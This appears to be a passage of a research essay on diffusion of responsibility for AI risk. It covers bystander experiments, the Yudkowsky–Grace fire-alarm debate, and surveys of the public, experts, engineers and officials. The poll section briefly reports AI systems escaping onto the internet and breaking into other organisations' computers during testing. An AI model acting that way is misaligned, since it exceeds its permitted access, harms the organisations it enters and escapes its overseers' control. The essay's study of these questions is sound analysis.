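In the seizure experiment, the willingness of the five witnesses to help fell almost exactly to this level, so by the end of the fit the victim was about as likely to have been helped with five witnesses as with one. But Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds, a victim with one witness had about a 50% chance of having been helped, while a victim with five had none. After the first minute, the chance was high whatever the number of witnesses. The presence of other witnesses mainly delayed help, as Campos-Mercade also later found when the cost of waiting was explicit.

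The smoke-room experiment had a different result. A group of three would have been as likely as a lone student to report the smoke if each member independently had a 37% chance of doing so, but groups reported it only as often as if each had a 15% chance. The likely reason is that the students did not decide independently, because they could see each other's faces and took each other's calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Witnesses in separate rooms cannot mislead each other in this way. Philpot and colleagues cite a re-analysis of older experiments which found that, when bystanders were separated but knew of each other, larger groups were more likely to provide help.

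The forum essay *Bystander Apathy* states as a general rule that larger groups are less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively". That is true of the smoke experiment, but not of the seizure experiment after the first minute, and the street recordings suggest that larger groups are more likely to act. Whether the rule applies to AI therefore depends largely on how the people who notice a problem are connected. Outside researchers who test the same model in different countries resemble the students on the intercom in the seizure experiment, while colleagues who discuss a worrying test result in the same meeting are more like the students in the smoke-filled room.

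### The fire-alarm argument

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, applied the smoke-room experiment to society's response to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He argued that people were failing to act on AGI, like subjects who stayed seated as the room filled with smoke, and that no signal equivalent to a fire alarm would ever prompt them to act.

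The argument starts from Yudkowsky's view that a fire alarm supplies common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire, since most alarms are false, but people who smell it still hesitate. They believe they are unsure whether there is a fire, when they are really worried about what the others will think.

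He offered a way to check for this mistake. Someone who feels too uncertain to act on a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years can imagine that everyone else on Earth also believes in that 50% chance and thinks it right to act on it. The evidence is the same in that world, so if acting feels much easier there, the hesitation came from other people's views, not doubt about the date.

Yudkowsky also expected every sign of approaching AGI to be open to dispute. When a computer beats a champion at chess or Go, it may mean that machines are becoming more intelligent, or that the game required less intelligence than people had thought. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. If leading experts can't see what is coming, there will be no moment when everybody agrees that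 it has arrived, and people who wait for that agreement before acting will act too late.

Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, like the one in the original experiment, is a case of pluralistic ignorance. Nobody in it is relying on anyone else to put out the fire. So even if he was right about why people failed to act on AGI, that would not mean they had left the job to the companies or the government.

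### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but doubts that fire alarms cure the embarrassment or that people need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm ringing, the person who was alone jumped up to investigate, but those surrounded by actors stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and some grew visibly nervous. Quite a few seemed to assume that someone would lead them out if it mattered.

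That assumption is closer to diffusion of responsibility than anything in the smoke-room experiment. These people had noticed the warning but did nothing because they expected somebody in charge to act, and they left readily once a person in a high-visibility vest told them to.

Grace thinks that alarms work in several ways. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise. They also give a cautious person an impersonal reason to leave, so that leaving does not look like personal anxiety. In schools and dormitories, they carry the authority of an institution that disapproves of anyone who stays. Many of these effects can come gradually, and some already existed for AI when Grace wrote in 2021. Anyone who wanted to voice concern could cite a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.

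Grace argues that groups usually become alarmed step by step. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and agrees, and a third goes to look. Each remark makes it easier to say something slightly more serious. The first person to leave takes the greatest social risk and lowers it for everyone who follows. She sees the same gradual pattern in earlier scares. A few scientists worried about recombinant DNA experiments, despite colleagues' objections, before the field met at Asilomar in California to discuss the danger. National bans on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which presumably followed the concern of a smaller group.

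She also questions whether the groups in the smoke room were wrong, since there was no fire. A person who sees that two others are unconcerned has more information than a person alone, and may be right to relax. Perhaps people on their own are too easily frightened. This is a fair defence of the students, but it offers less reassurance about AI, because other people's calm is informative only if they have looked into the matter. In the smoke room, each student's calm rested partly on the others'.

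Grace's evidence is informal. She draws on videos, tweets about ignored alarms and her own experience, and says she is unsure about several of the historical cases. A few examples are enough to show that groups can become alarmed without an alarm, but not that they do so in time. Grace grants that this gradual process may be too slow and too timid for AI, which narrows her disagreement with Yudkowsky. He tells individuals to stop waiting for a signal, while she tells them to allow for a general bias towards nonchalance and look for ways to reduce it.

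She suggests that it is easier to write cautious rules before an emergency than to make cautious decisions during one. Someone who writes an evacuation rule years in advance, far from any smoke, does not look frightened, and the warden who later enforces it is only following the rule. A law that required a company to halt a release after a particular test result would work the same way, because the engineer who halted it would not have to justify her own fear.

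### The alarm of autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, people in the field no longer had to hide their fear of AI. A Center for AI Safety newsletter reported in September that public attention had surged after a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning of human extinction. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

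These events fit Grace's account of how concern spreads better than the idea that people sit still and do nothing. Evidence had accumulated for years, and individuals staked their reputations before the wider public took notice. No single discovery made everyone agree, but Yudkowsky had predicted that too. He had also allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for open concern shortly before AGI arrived. If AGI is close, the alarm of 2026 is compatible with his view and may have come too late to be of much use. If AGI is still decades away, he was too pessimistic about how long embarrassment would keep people quiet. It is not possible to tell which is true from the alarm alone.

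It also lacked an obvious response, whereas everyone who hears a fire alarm knows to leave the building. Grace makes a similar point about the bombing of Hiroshima, which must have made the danger of nuclear weapons plain to everyone, but not what they should do about it. People who were frightened of AI in 2026 could want a halt to development, compulsory testing or more research on safety, and those who agreed about the danger could spend years disagreeing about how to respond.

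Once people say openly that they are afraid, pluralistic ignorance explains less of any remaining inaction, because people know that others see the danger too. Their situation is then closer to the seizure experiment than to the smoke experiment. Witnesses to the seizure knew that somebody was in trouble and that others knew it too, but could not see whether anyone had gone for help.

### From strangers in a room to companies and governments

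Some of what happened in the intercom experiment could plausibly happen with AI. The students responded more slowly merely because they believed others were listening. Citizens who know that a regulator exists but cannot see its inspectors' daily work are in a similar position, as is a government that assumes another country's safety institute has tested a model. Both can start relying on others to act without seeing them do so. Like the distressed students, a person can also be frightened by a danger and still be undecided about whether they are responsible for acting.

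Other features of the experiments have no counterpart among AI companies and governments. Darley and Latané kept the students from communicating, and they noted that communication might have counteracted the diffusion of responsibility. AI companies and governments can call each other, publish their test results and agree on who does what. They also know each other, and Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect among people who were not strangers. If the institutions do communicate, these differences should make diffusion less severe for them than for the students.

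No student who had stayed put for three minutes after the seizure went for help later. By contrast, legislators who fail to act on AI in one session can return to it in the next, and a company faces the decision again with each new model. But a danger that grows over years can become familiar. Grace mentions people who guard against this by deciding in advance which development will make them act, so that they don't have to trust their reactions when it comes.

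Legal duties change the situation more deeply. The students had no assigned role, and the experimenter had deliberately removed himself from the situation. A law, by contrast, can make a particular company or agency responsible for a particular risk. That organisation then has less excuse to wait for others, while everyone else has somebody to rely on, like the people in the film who waited for staff to lead them out.

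Bystander research is a poor guide to why a company fails to act, because the company has money at stake. The students gained nothing from the victim's seizure, whereas a frontier developer earns its income from the product that may be dangerous. It might neglect a risk for that reason even if it were the only company in the world, so its inaction alone is not evidence of diffusion of responsibility.

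Helping was also unusually simple in these studies. In the experiments, a student only had to walk down the corridor, where an assistant took over and soon sent back word that everything was under control. In the street conflicts, researchers counted a single calming gesture as intervening. That is why extra witnesses improved the victim's chances so much. But a hundred people who report the same dangerous AI model achieve no more than one if the official who receives the reports cannot understand them or has no power to stop the release.

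## Surveys of whom the public holds responsible

Pollsters ask people who ought to act, whereas the bystander experiments recorded what people did. Poll results on AI seem to conflict. In some polls the public puts most of the responsibility on the companies that build AI, in others on government, and in a few on everybody. Much of the conflict comes from how the pollsters framed the question.

### Blame for a break-in, and rules to prevent the next one

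In 2026, after reports that AI systems had escaped onto the internet and broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% government or regulators, and 7% the company whose computers the AI had entered, while 14% did not know. People over 65 were somewhat more likely than younger people to blame the engineers, but every age group chose the company that built the system by a wide margin.

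Only 8% of Britons named government as the party most responsible for the break-ins, but 61% wanted stricter government regulation of AI testing. At least 53% must therefore have wanted stricter regulation without naming government as most responsible. They blamed the company for the break-ins but still thought the government had a duty to prevent more of them.

The most popular measure, with 64% support, was to make companies legally liable for damage their AI systems cause. Independent audits before deployment had 42% support, and industry self-regulation and voluntary codes had 24%. Respondents could support several measures, so those who did not support self-regulation did not necessarily oppose it. Some may have thought it harmless but insufficient. The three more popular measures would all give an outside court, regulator or auditor some power over the company.

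The question about blame allowed only one answer, and the five answers add up to 99%, so there was no option such as "all of them equally". Respondents who thought responsibility was shared had to pick the party most to blame or say they did not know.

### Answers in people's own words

In August 2025, Li and colleagues asked 960 people in the United States who should address the potential harms of generative AI. Participants first worked through an everyday scenario about a chatbot, then answered in their own words. Government appeared in 48.9% of the answers and AI companies in 46.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Users appeared in 11.6% and the general public in 7.1%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one answer could name several parties, and 29.5% of participants wanted a joint effort.

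Participants often thought that the companies were best placed to fix the problems because "They built it", and that government was needed to make sure they did. They also wanted users to check what chatbots told them and schools to teach people how. Few mentioned researchers or auditors, but 42% of YouGov respondents in Britain supported independent audits when these were listed as an option. People may approve of a safeguard they did not think to mention, so a group's absence from free answers is weak evidence that people reject a role for it.

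These participants were unusually familiar with generative AI. Of them, 93% used at least one generative AI tool and 85% used ChatGPT, whereas a national survey had found that only 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Even so, they mostly knew about failures that users can see, such as invented facts, and rarely mentioned those that begin earlier, in how a company collects its data or decides what to release. People cannot ask companies to prevent failures they have never heard of, so open-ended answers may understate what the public would expect of them if it knew more.

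### Is "everyone together" a form of diffusion?

An answer such as "we all need to work together" could reflect the weakened sense of duty that Darley and Latané saw in witnesses who were not alone, since it leaves nobody in particular to start. It could also reflect a considered view that no single group can handle the risks. A company can build safeguards into a model but cannot pass a law, and neither the company nor the legislature can stop a student from copying a chatbot's mistake into an essay.

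One way to tell shared responsibility from diffused responsibility is to check whether people assign tasks to the parties they name. If someone thinks that developers should install safeguards, government should require them and users should check the results, it will be clear afterwards who failed, but not if they only think that everybody should be careful. Many of Li and colleagues' participants did name tasks, but the study does not report how many of the 29.5% who wanted a joint effort did so.

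Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, had lay participants read short stories, set five years in the future, about harm that generative AI might do through the news media, such as spreading misinformation or making people addicted. Participants then listed who could prevent the harm and what each of them should do. The researchers merged similar suggestions and removed those that could not become policy, which left 228 pairs of a party and a task, covering ten kinds of harm. For example, they kept the suggestion that schools should promote healthy use of generative AI and removed the suggestion that families and friends should hold interventions for people addicted to AI-made content.

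Lay people can evidently divide up the work when asked. However, the survey form had four boxes for the parties and a task box beside each, which encouraged this, so the result does not show that people think this way unprompted.

Some support for joint action may be little more than a willingness to accept any regulator proposed. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of earlier polls, describes a global survey from October 2022 in which 70% wanted government and industry to regulate AI together. But 67% wanted government and existing regulators to do it, 67% wanted an independent AI regulator and 64% wanted industry to do it, so many respondents must have approved of several of these arrangements.

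The 7.1% of participants who named the general public may matter more for diffusion of responsibility than the 29.5% who wanted a joint effort. Some of the 7.1% wanted the public to hold companies and governments to account, and new oversight may depend on that pressure. Nearly half of the participants wanted government to deal with the harms, but few mentioned the voters who might have to make it do so. People can leave voters out of a short written answer and still think voters have a role, but the omission suggests that most people expect others to provide oversight and don't see themselves as helping to bring it about.

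### Why the ranking changes from poll to poll

An older survey found nearly the reverse of the British result. *Who is responsible?* (David and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 525 US adults about the responsibilities of individuals, corporations and governments, and respondents gave corporations the least. Several differences between the two surveys could explain this. YouGov asked about blame for an incident in which a company's own system had broken into somebody else's computers. David and colleagues asked about governing AI in general, which is a continuing duty and sounds like a government's job. They also asked explicitly about individuals, whereas few of Li and colleagues' participants thought of users or the public unprompted. The surveys also differed in country and date, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

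David and colleagues also found that the belief that corporations are responsible was related to both ethical concerns about AI and trust in it. The belief that the government is responsible was related to ethical concerns. One person who says companies are responsible may therefore mean that they can manage the task, while another may mean that they have to answer for the danger.

Two Fox News polls, taken five months apart by the same polling firms, isolate the effect of how the question is asked somewhat better. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a poll in which about 1,000 registered voters chose one answer when asked who should oversee AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a poll of similar size in which voters could give several parties "a great deal of responsibility".

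| Party | December 2025: the one that should oversee AI | May 2026: should have a great deal of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Tech industry | 28% | 54% |
| State governments | 26% | 39% |
| Congress | 24% | not offered |
| President | 11% | not offered |
| Federal government | not offered | 51% |

The tech industry comes first in both columns, but both leads are weak. In December, 61% of voters chose some part of government, and industry led only because the options split those voters among the states, Congress and the president. In May, industry's lead over the federal government was within the margin of error. The May totals also show that many voters wanted more than one group to carry a large share of the responsibility, which the December format had hidden.

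Technology companies can rank lower when a poll offers different choices. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how such systems develop. Technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Fox News had not offered scientific bodies as a choice. Which party the public appears to hold "most responsible" therefore depends partly on how many alternatives the pollster listed and how finely the list divided them.

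### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

The American polls of September 2026 are much more consistent, because they mostly concern what people fear and which safeguards they want. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's respondents also preferred slowing development (47%) to stopping it until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems (30%).

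In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. The British question was about break-ins during testing, for which the developer is the obvious culprit. People who think first of criminals or hostile states using AI may spread the responsibility more widely.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted in the last week of September. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten wanted the US government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

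That autumn's alarm seems to have changed basic attitudes less than the burst of public attention would imply. In February, 63% of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are not strictly comparable, since Pew recorded 16% as unsure, but Quinnipiac also found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

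The size of the majority for AI safeguards depends on the trade-off the question presents. When the question named no trade-off, 91% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Support for making companies meet independent safety standards was 86%, even though the question included a warning that this might slow development. In the Fox News poll of May, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that when respondents had to choose between strict regulation because of the risks and minimal regulation for the sake of innovation, 59% chose strict and 25% minimal. All these questions produced majorities for safeguards, but none asked respondents to give up anything of their own for them, such as time,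 money or a vote they would otherwise have cast for another reason.

### Trust in those who would have to act

People who want government to control AI do not necessarily trust politicians to do it well. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Thirty-one percent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. The distrust predates the autumn's alarm, since 63% of voters in a Fox News poll earlier in 2026 lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023.

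Trust in companies is also low. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The Quinnipiac figures concern AI developers, while Bentley and Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which deploy AI if they are involved with it at all.

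The most detailed question about institutions comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports its survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 48% of respondents gave the highest score on a ten-point scale and 78% gave at least a 6. Respondents then picked the one party they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, and partnerships between government and business or among several countries.

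"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The support for a multinational body is surprising because most respondents had said American leadership in AI was important and had been worried about Chinese leadership. This support was stronger among people who thought monitoring was especially important, who were also less inclined to trust private firms.

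Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could just as well express distrust of every institution on the list. The difference matters for diffusion of responsibility because people who have never thought about who should run powerful AI may assume that the right people are taking care of it, while those who have considered and rejected every candidate have nobody to rely on. The wording also refers to managing and operating AI systems, which is different from overseeing them. A respondent who wanted private firms to run the systems and the government to inspect them would have had no way to say so.

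### What people expect government to do

People's judgments of what government has done so far also hint at what they expect from it. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 13% of adults thought the government was doing enough to regulate AI and 74% thought it was not, a slightly less favorable result than a year earlier. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said government had done too little, rather than too much or about the right amount, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But people who are dissatisfied now may still expect government to do more later.

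In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether they thought US government policy would "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways".

| Answer | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly will | 6% | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Probably will | 26% | 17% | 21% | 40% |
| Probably will not | 47% | 51% | 53% | 38% |
| Certainly will not | 20% | 29% | 23% | 9% |

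People who do less about AI risk because they are relying on the government must expect it to act. Only 32% of respondents did, so at most roughly a third of the public could be diffusing responsibility in this way.

The limit is rough because the question set a high bar and left "appropriate" undefined. Someone who doubts that any policy could stop students from cheating with AI might answer "probably will not" and still assume that officials would step in before a catastrophe. The 32% is also well above the 13% who thought two months earlier that government was already doing enough. Different pollsters asked the two questions, so the gap is only suggestive. But it would include people who think the government is doing too little now and expect it to catch up, and waiting would seem reasonable to them.

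Reliance on government should be most common among Republicans, 52% of whom expected policy to work. In September, Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to call the risks of AI very serious (29% compared with 53%), according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A Republican who takes no interest in AI oversight may be counting on the administration or may see little danger. Some of the optimism may be loyalty to a Republican president more than a forecast about AI.

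Fewer polls cover how people expect companies to behave. When CBS News asked what AI companies were trying to achieve, 78% said more power for themselves and 71% said scientific and medical advances. People could believe both, and neither belief shows whether they expect the companies to be careful. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British poll from May 2023 that addressed this more directly, in which 18% were confident that technology companies would develop AI responsibly. In another poll they cite, 58% of British adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety. This older evidence suggests that people also have low expectations of companies and of international cooperation.

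### From opinion to effort

Low expectations do not necessarily lead to action. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about the AP-NORC poll. He feared that self-driving trucks would take his job, but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His reasoning was closer to that of Olson's citizen, whose own effort would change nothing, than to that of someone leaving the problem to somebody more capable.

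Other people may do nothing because they expect the harm to fall on someone else. In a British poll from May 2023 that Dreksler and colleagues describe, 64% thought that robotics and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their current job. If those people did nothing, they might have done so because they felt safe rather than because they trusted anyone to act.

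The polls firmly establish only the assignment step of the four-step test for harmful diffusion, since large majorities want companies, governments or both to deal with the risks. Pollsters have asked a few direct questions about expectation, and the answers are mostly pessimistic. Majorities also think government has done too little, but their belief in a shortfall is not a measurement of one.

None of these pollsters asked whether people had done less because they thought someone else would act, and people might not have noticed if they had. Comparing those who trust the government with those who don't would not show this either, because the two groups also differ in party and in how much they worry. Testing for the effect requires an experiment that changes whether people expect others to act.

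## Surveys of experts, AI researchers and officials

Like the public, specialists in AI risk hold companies and governments responsible. But many of the engineers and local officials researchers have questioned do not expect to address the risks themselves.

### Two parties at the top of the scale

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw how the others had rated each item and why, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

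For each risk they knew about, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of party were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). In each rating, they weighed the party's obligation, capability and causal influence together.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) scored equally high on most of them. Saeri and colleagues explain the developers' ratings by noting that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard built into it can reduce many risks at once. Deployers and users may act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

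An older, smaller survey by the data-science charity DataKind UK (2019) had a less definite result. When respondents were asked who was ultimately responsible for keeping AI from harming society, the most popular answer, at 26%, was that different bodies should share the responsibility. The format may explain part of the difference, since the Delphi experts rated each party separately and could call both developers and governments "primarily responsible" for the same risk.

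The experts placed most of the responsibility on two of the seven parties, developers and regulators. An even split would have let each party point to six others. In the volunteer's dilemma, a group of two rarely fails, but only because either player can do the whole job. Neither developers nor regulators can do that here, since developers cannot pass laws and regulators cannot retrain models. A developer might delay an expensive precaution until the law requires it, while a regulator delays writing the law until developers have worked out which precautions are effective. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether either party expects the other to act.

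One panellist thought it was a mistake to give governments this kind of responsibility. The panellist argued that a government's duty is to hold the responsible party to account, not to deal with the risk itself, just as judges are not responsible for crimes. On that view the two jobs are separate, so neither party has a good excuse for leaving its own job to the other. A company may still test a model less carefully if it expects an inspector to catch its mistakes. Another panellist held governments responsible "even more than private companies" because it is their job to protect the public.

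Panellists also disagreed about the responsibility of customers and users. One said that protecting call-centre workers is the job of the call centres that replace them with chatbots, and compared chatbot makers to makers of solar cells, who do not have to look after unemployed coal miners. Another warned that if knife makers had to answer for stabbings, they would sell only blunt knives. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also gives the customer a larger role than most of the panel did. It proposes keeping the regulated organisation that uses an AI system primarily responsible, while recognising its suppliers' responsibility according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreements about responsibility as largely moral, so more data will not necessarily resolve them.

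### Those exposed to the risks and those able to reduce them

For most risks, the experts gave "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees subject to decisions made with AI) a median responsibility rating of only 2 or 3. Yet they rated these people, along with AI users, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. One panellist wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk", and that holding them responsible would misplace accountability.

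The experts typically gave developers a vulnerability score of 3 or 4. Developers face lawsuits, damage to their reputations and new regulation, but not the direct harms that fall on users and the public. Companies that supply computing power and data scored only 2 on most risks. The experts also gave these companies comparatively little responsibility, although AI developers depend on their equipment.

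Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a moral hazard, meaning that a party has less reason to be careful because others bear the consequences. Competition between developers makes it worse. Governments could correct the incentive with regulation, legal liability, compulsory insurance or disclosure rules, which would make companies bear costs that now fall on the public. But competition also gives companies a reason to lobby for weaker rules or offer self-regulation instead. Saeri and colleagues therefore warn that governments and companies may both become weaker safeguards when each ought to make up for the other's failures. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many parties share a responsibility and so nobody holds it.

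This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on economic theory and earlier research, because the experts did not rate anyone's incentives. Most of it also describes free riding rather than diffusion of responsibility. A company that lobbies against regulation, for instance, is not relying on the government to step in.

Some of the panellists' comments support the account. One said that regulators are probably "not directly hurt" when governance fails, because they have merely failed in their jobs. Another was more hopeful about companies, arguing that developers have good reason to avoid a disaster that would turn the public and regulators against them. This panellist suggested that developers could police one another through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less certain that anything similar would work between countries.

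The seven categories did not include voters. The experts rated members of the public as people affected by AI, who can do little about how a model is designed. The experts might have rated the same people higher as voters, since voting gives them some power over one of the two groups held most responsible.

### What AI researchers think creators owe

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects to its users.

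These researchers may not have been accepting a duty of their own. Most respondents (77%) worked at universities or other research organisations, and a professor who agreed with the statement may have been thinking of OpenAI or Google. "Held responsible" also suggests blame after a harm more than a duty to prevent it, and agreeing with the statement did not commit respondents to doing anything.

The same researchers answered an open question about what worried them most. Nearly a quarter of the responses mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which happen after a system has left the laboratory. Only 3% concerned irresponsible behaviour by developers or users, and 2% concerned the conduct of large technology companies. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for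 how people use it.

The evidence for such a division is weak, however. A researcher can fear criminals and still think that the developer has a duty to stop them. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that few of those who worried about misuse described a specific case. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, also points out that the term "misuse" can leave it unclear who is responsible.

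*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, states that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". If "downstream" means after the main design decisions, the public would have little say over the choices that two thirds of researchers would hold creators responsible for.

The survey is also better evidence of researchers' views on everyday harms than on catastrophes. Only about 3% of the researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Many who agreed that creators should be accountable for "real-world impacts" were probably thinking of false information or lost jobs, and might have answered differently about a system that escaped human control.

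### Engineers who leave it to others

People who build AI products are often less willing to accept responsibility when an interviewer asks about their own work. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI commonly include questions for engineers about how their systems might cause harm, which the interviewees often regarded as outside their agency, capability or responsibility. The Delphi experts considered three similar factors when they gave developers their high ratings.

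According to a summary of the interviews published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, engineers could leave responsibility for bias to whoever had compiled the ready-made dataset they used, and responsibility for harmful uses to whoever bought the finished system. The summary compares this with Nike, which at first disclaimed responsibility for sweatshop conditions on the grounds that a subcontractor ran the factories where its shoes were made.

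Later work relies heavily on these interviews. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites them for its claim that modular systems diffuse responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites them, along with other research, for its argument that responsibility shared between teams or levels of management can become so diluted that nobody is accountable for a harm. The three works agree, but they do not provide three independent sets of evidence.

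In other interview studies, developers passed responsibility to users. One project in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) was a test that people could take unsupervised and that could affect the diagnosis of memory illnesses. Its developers thought it was enough to make the user responsible and to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports that developers passed the main responsibility to users even when the developers themselves felt committed to preventing harm.

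Some developers also leave risks to their employers. In *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024), a study of software developers who use AI tools at work, eleven developers thought the company should manage the risks, and four wanted a specialised team to do it. One said that preventing leaks of company data was "up to the management of the company" or its security team. This may be a sensible division of labour if the company has such a team and the team knows which tools the developers use.

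None of this proves that the developers took less care because they expected someone else to take more. The teams in *Implementing Ethics in AI* had not discussed how their systems might affect people, which looks like reduced effort, but they also believed that only physical harm mattered and that their systems could not cause any. People who see no danger are not relying on someone else to deal with it. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of earlier research, lists modularity as one of four common barriers to responsible practice, along with the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and the culture of the organisation. An engineer who cannot stop a release may do nothing even if she is sure that nobody else will stop it.

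Research on trust between suppliers and customers comes closer to showing reliance. Balayn and Yurrita (2025) interviewed 71 practitioners who work in the supply chains of large language models. They concluded that people may rely on others in the chain more or less than is justified when they know little about the chain or when differences in power are involved. As an example of relying too much, a Delphi panellist wrote that many developers simply turn on a cloud provider's bias detection and trust that it works as advertised. If that is accurate, these developers check less because they expect the provider to have checked, as the product managers interviewed by Smith and colleagues did with other teams. But this is one anonymous expert's impression, and nobody has measured how common the habit is.

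Some engineers accept responsibility, and the number who appear to may depend on how they are asked. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2020), which concerned privacy in software generally, combined interviews with a survey. The six engineers interviewed made 30 comments about their responsibility, and in 11 of them they assigned it to someone else. One described handing companies the code and all the rights to it, and said "then they can do whatever they want". In the survey, however, 63% of engineers felt responsible for building privacy into their systems, and those in management felt more responsible than the rest.

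Engineers who accept responsibility for "AI safety" may also mean something narrower than the Delphi experts did. The developers interviewed for *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) build software on top of AI models. When asked about AI safety, they described specific technical failures in their own products. A developer can take great care to prevent such failures without considering what the underlying model might do when someone else uses it.

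### Officials who want regulation but do not expect to write it

Evidence about how officials see their own role is more limited, and the most useful survey covers only local government in the United States. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

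Most of these officials (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, while 30% thought it likely. About half (52%) said they were not adequately informed to make such decisions, and 30% said they were.

These answers could reflect diffusion of responsibility, with officials calling for regulation but leaving it to other officials, but there are other possible explanations. A township council has no power to make a frontier developer test its models, so its members can reasonably look to the state or to Washington. The officials were also predicting whether decisions would reach them, which is different from refusing to make any. Someone who feels badly informed may hold back whether or not anyone else is likely to act.

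Still, local officials may have more influence than they expect. Hatz and colleagues note that Seattle's AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law. Officials who assume that AI policy is made elsewhere could miss similar opportunities, although the survey did not test whether those who expected no decisions also prepared less.

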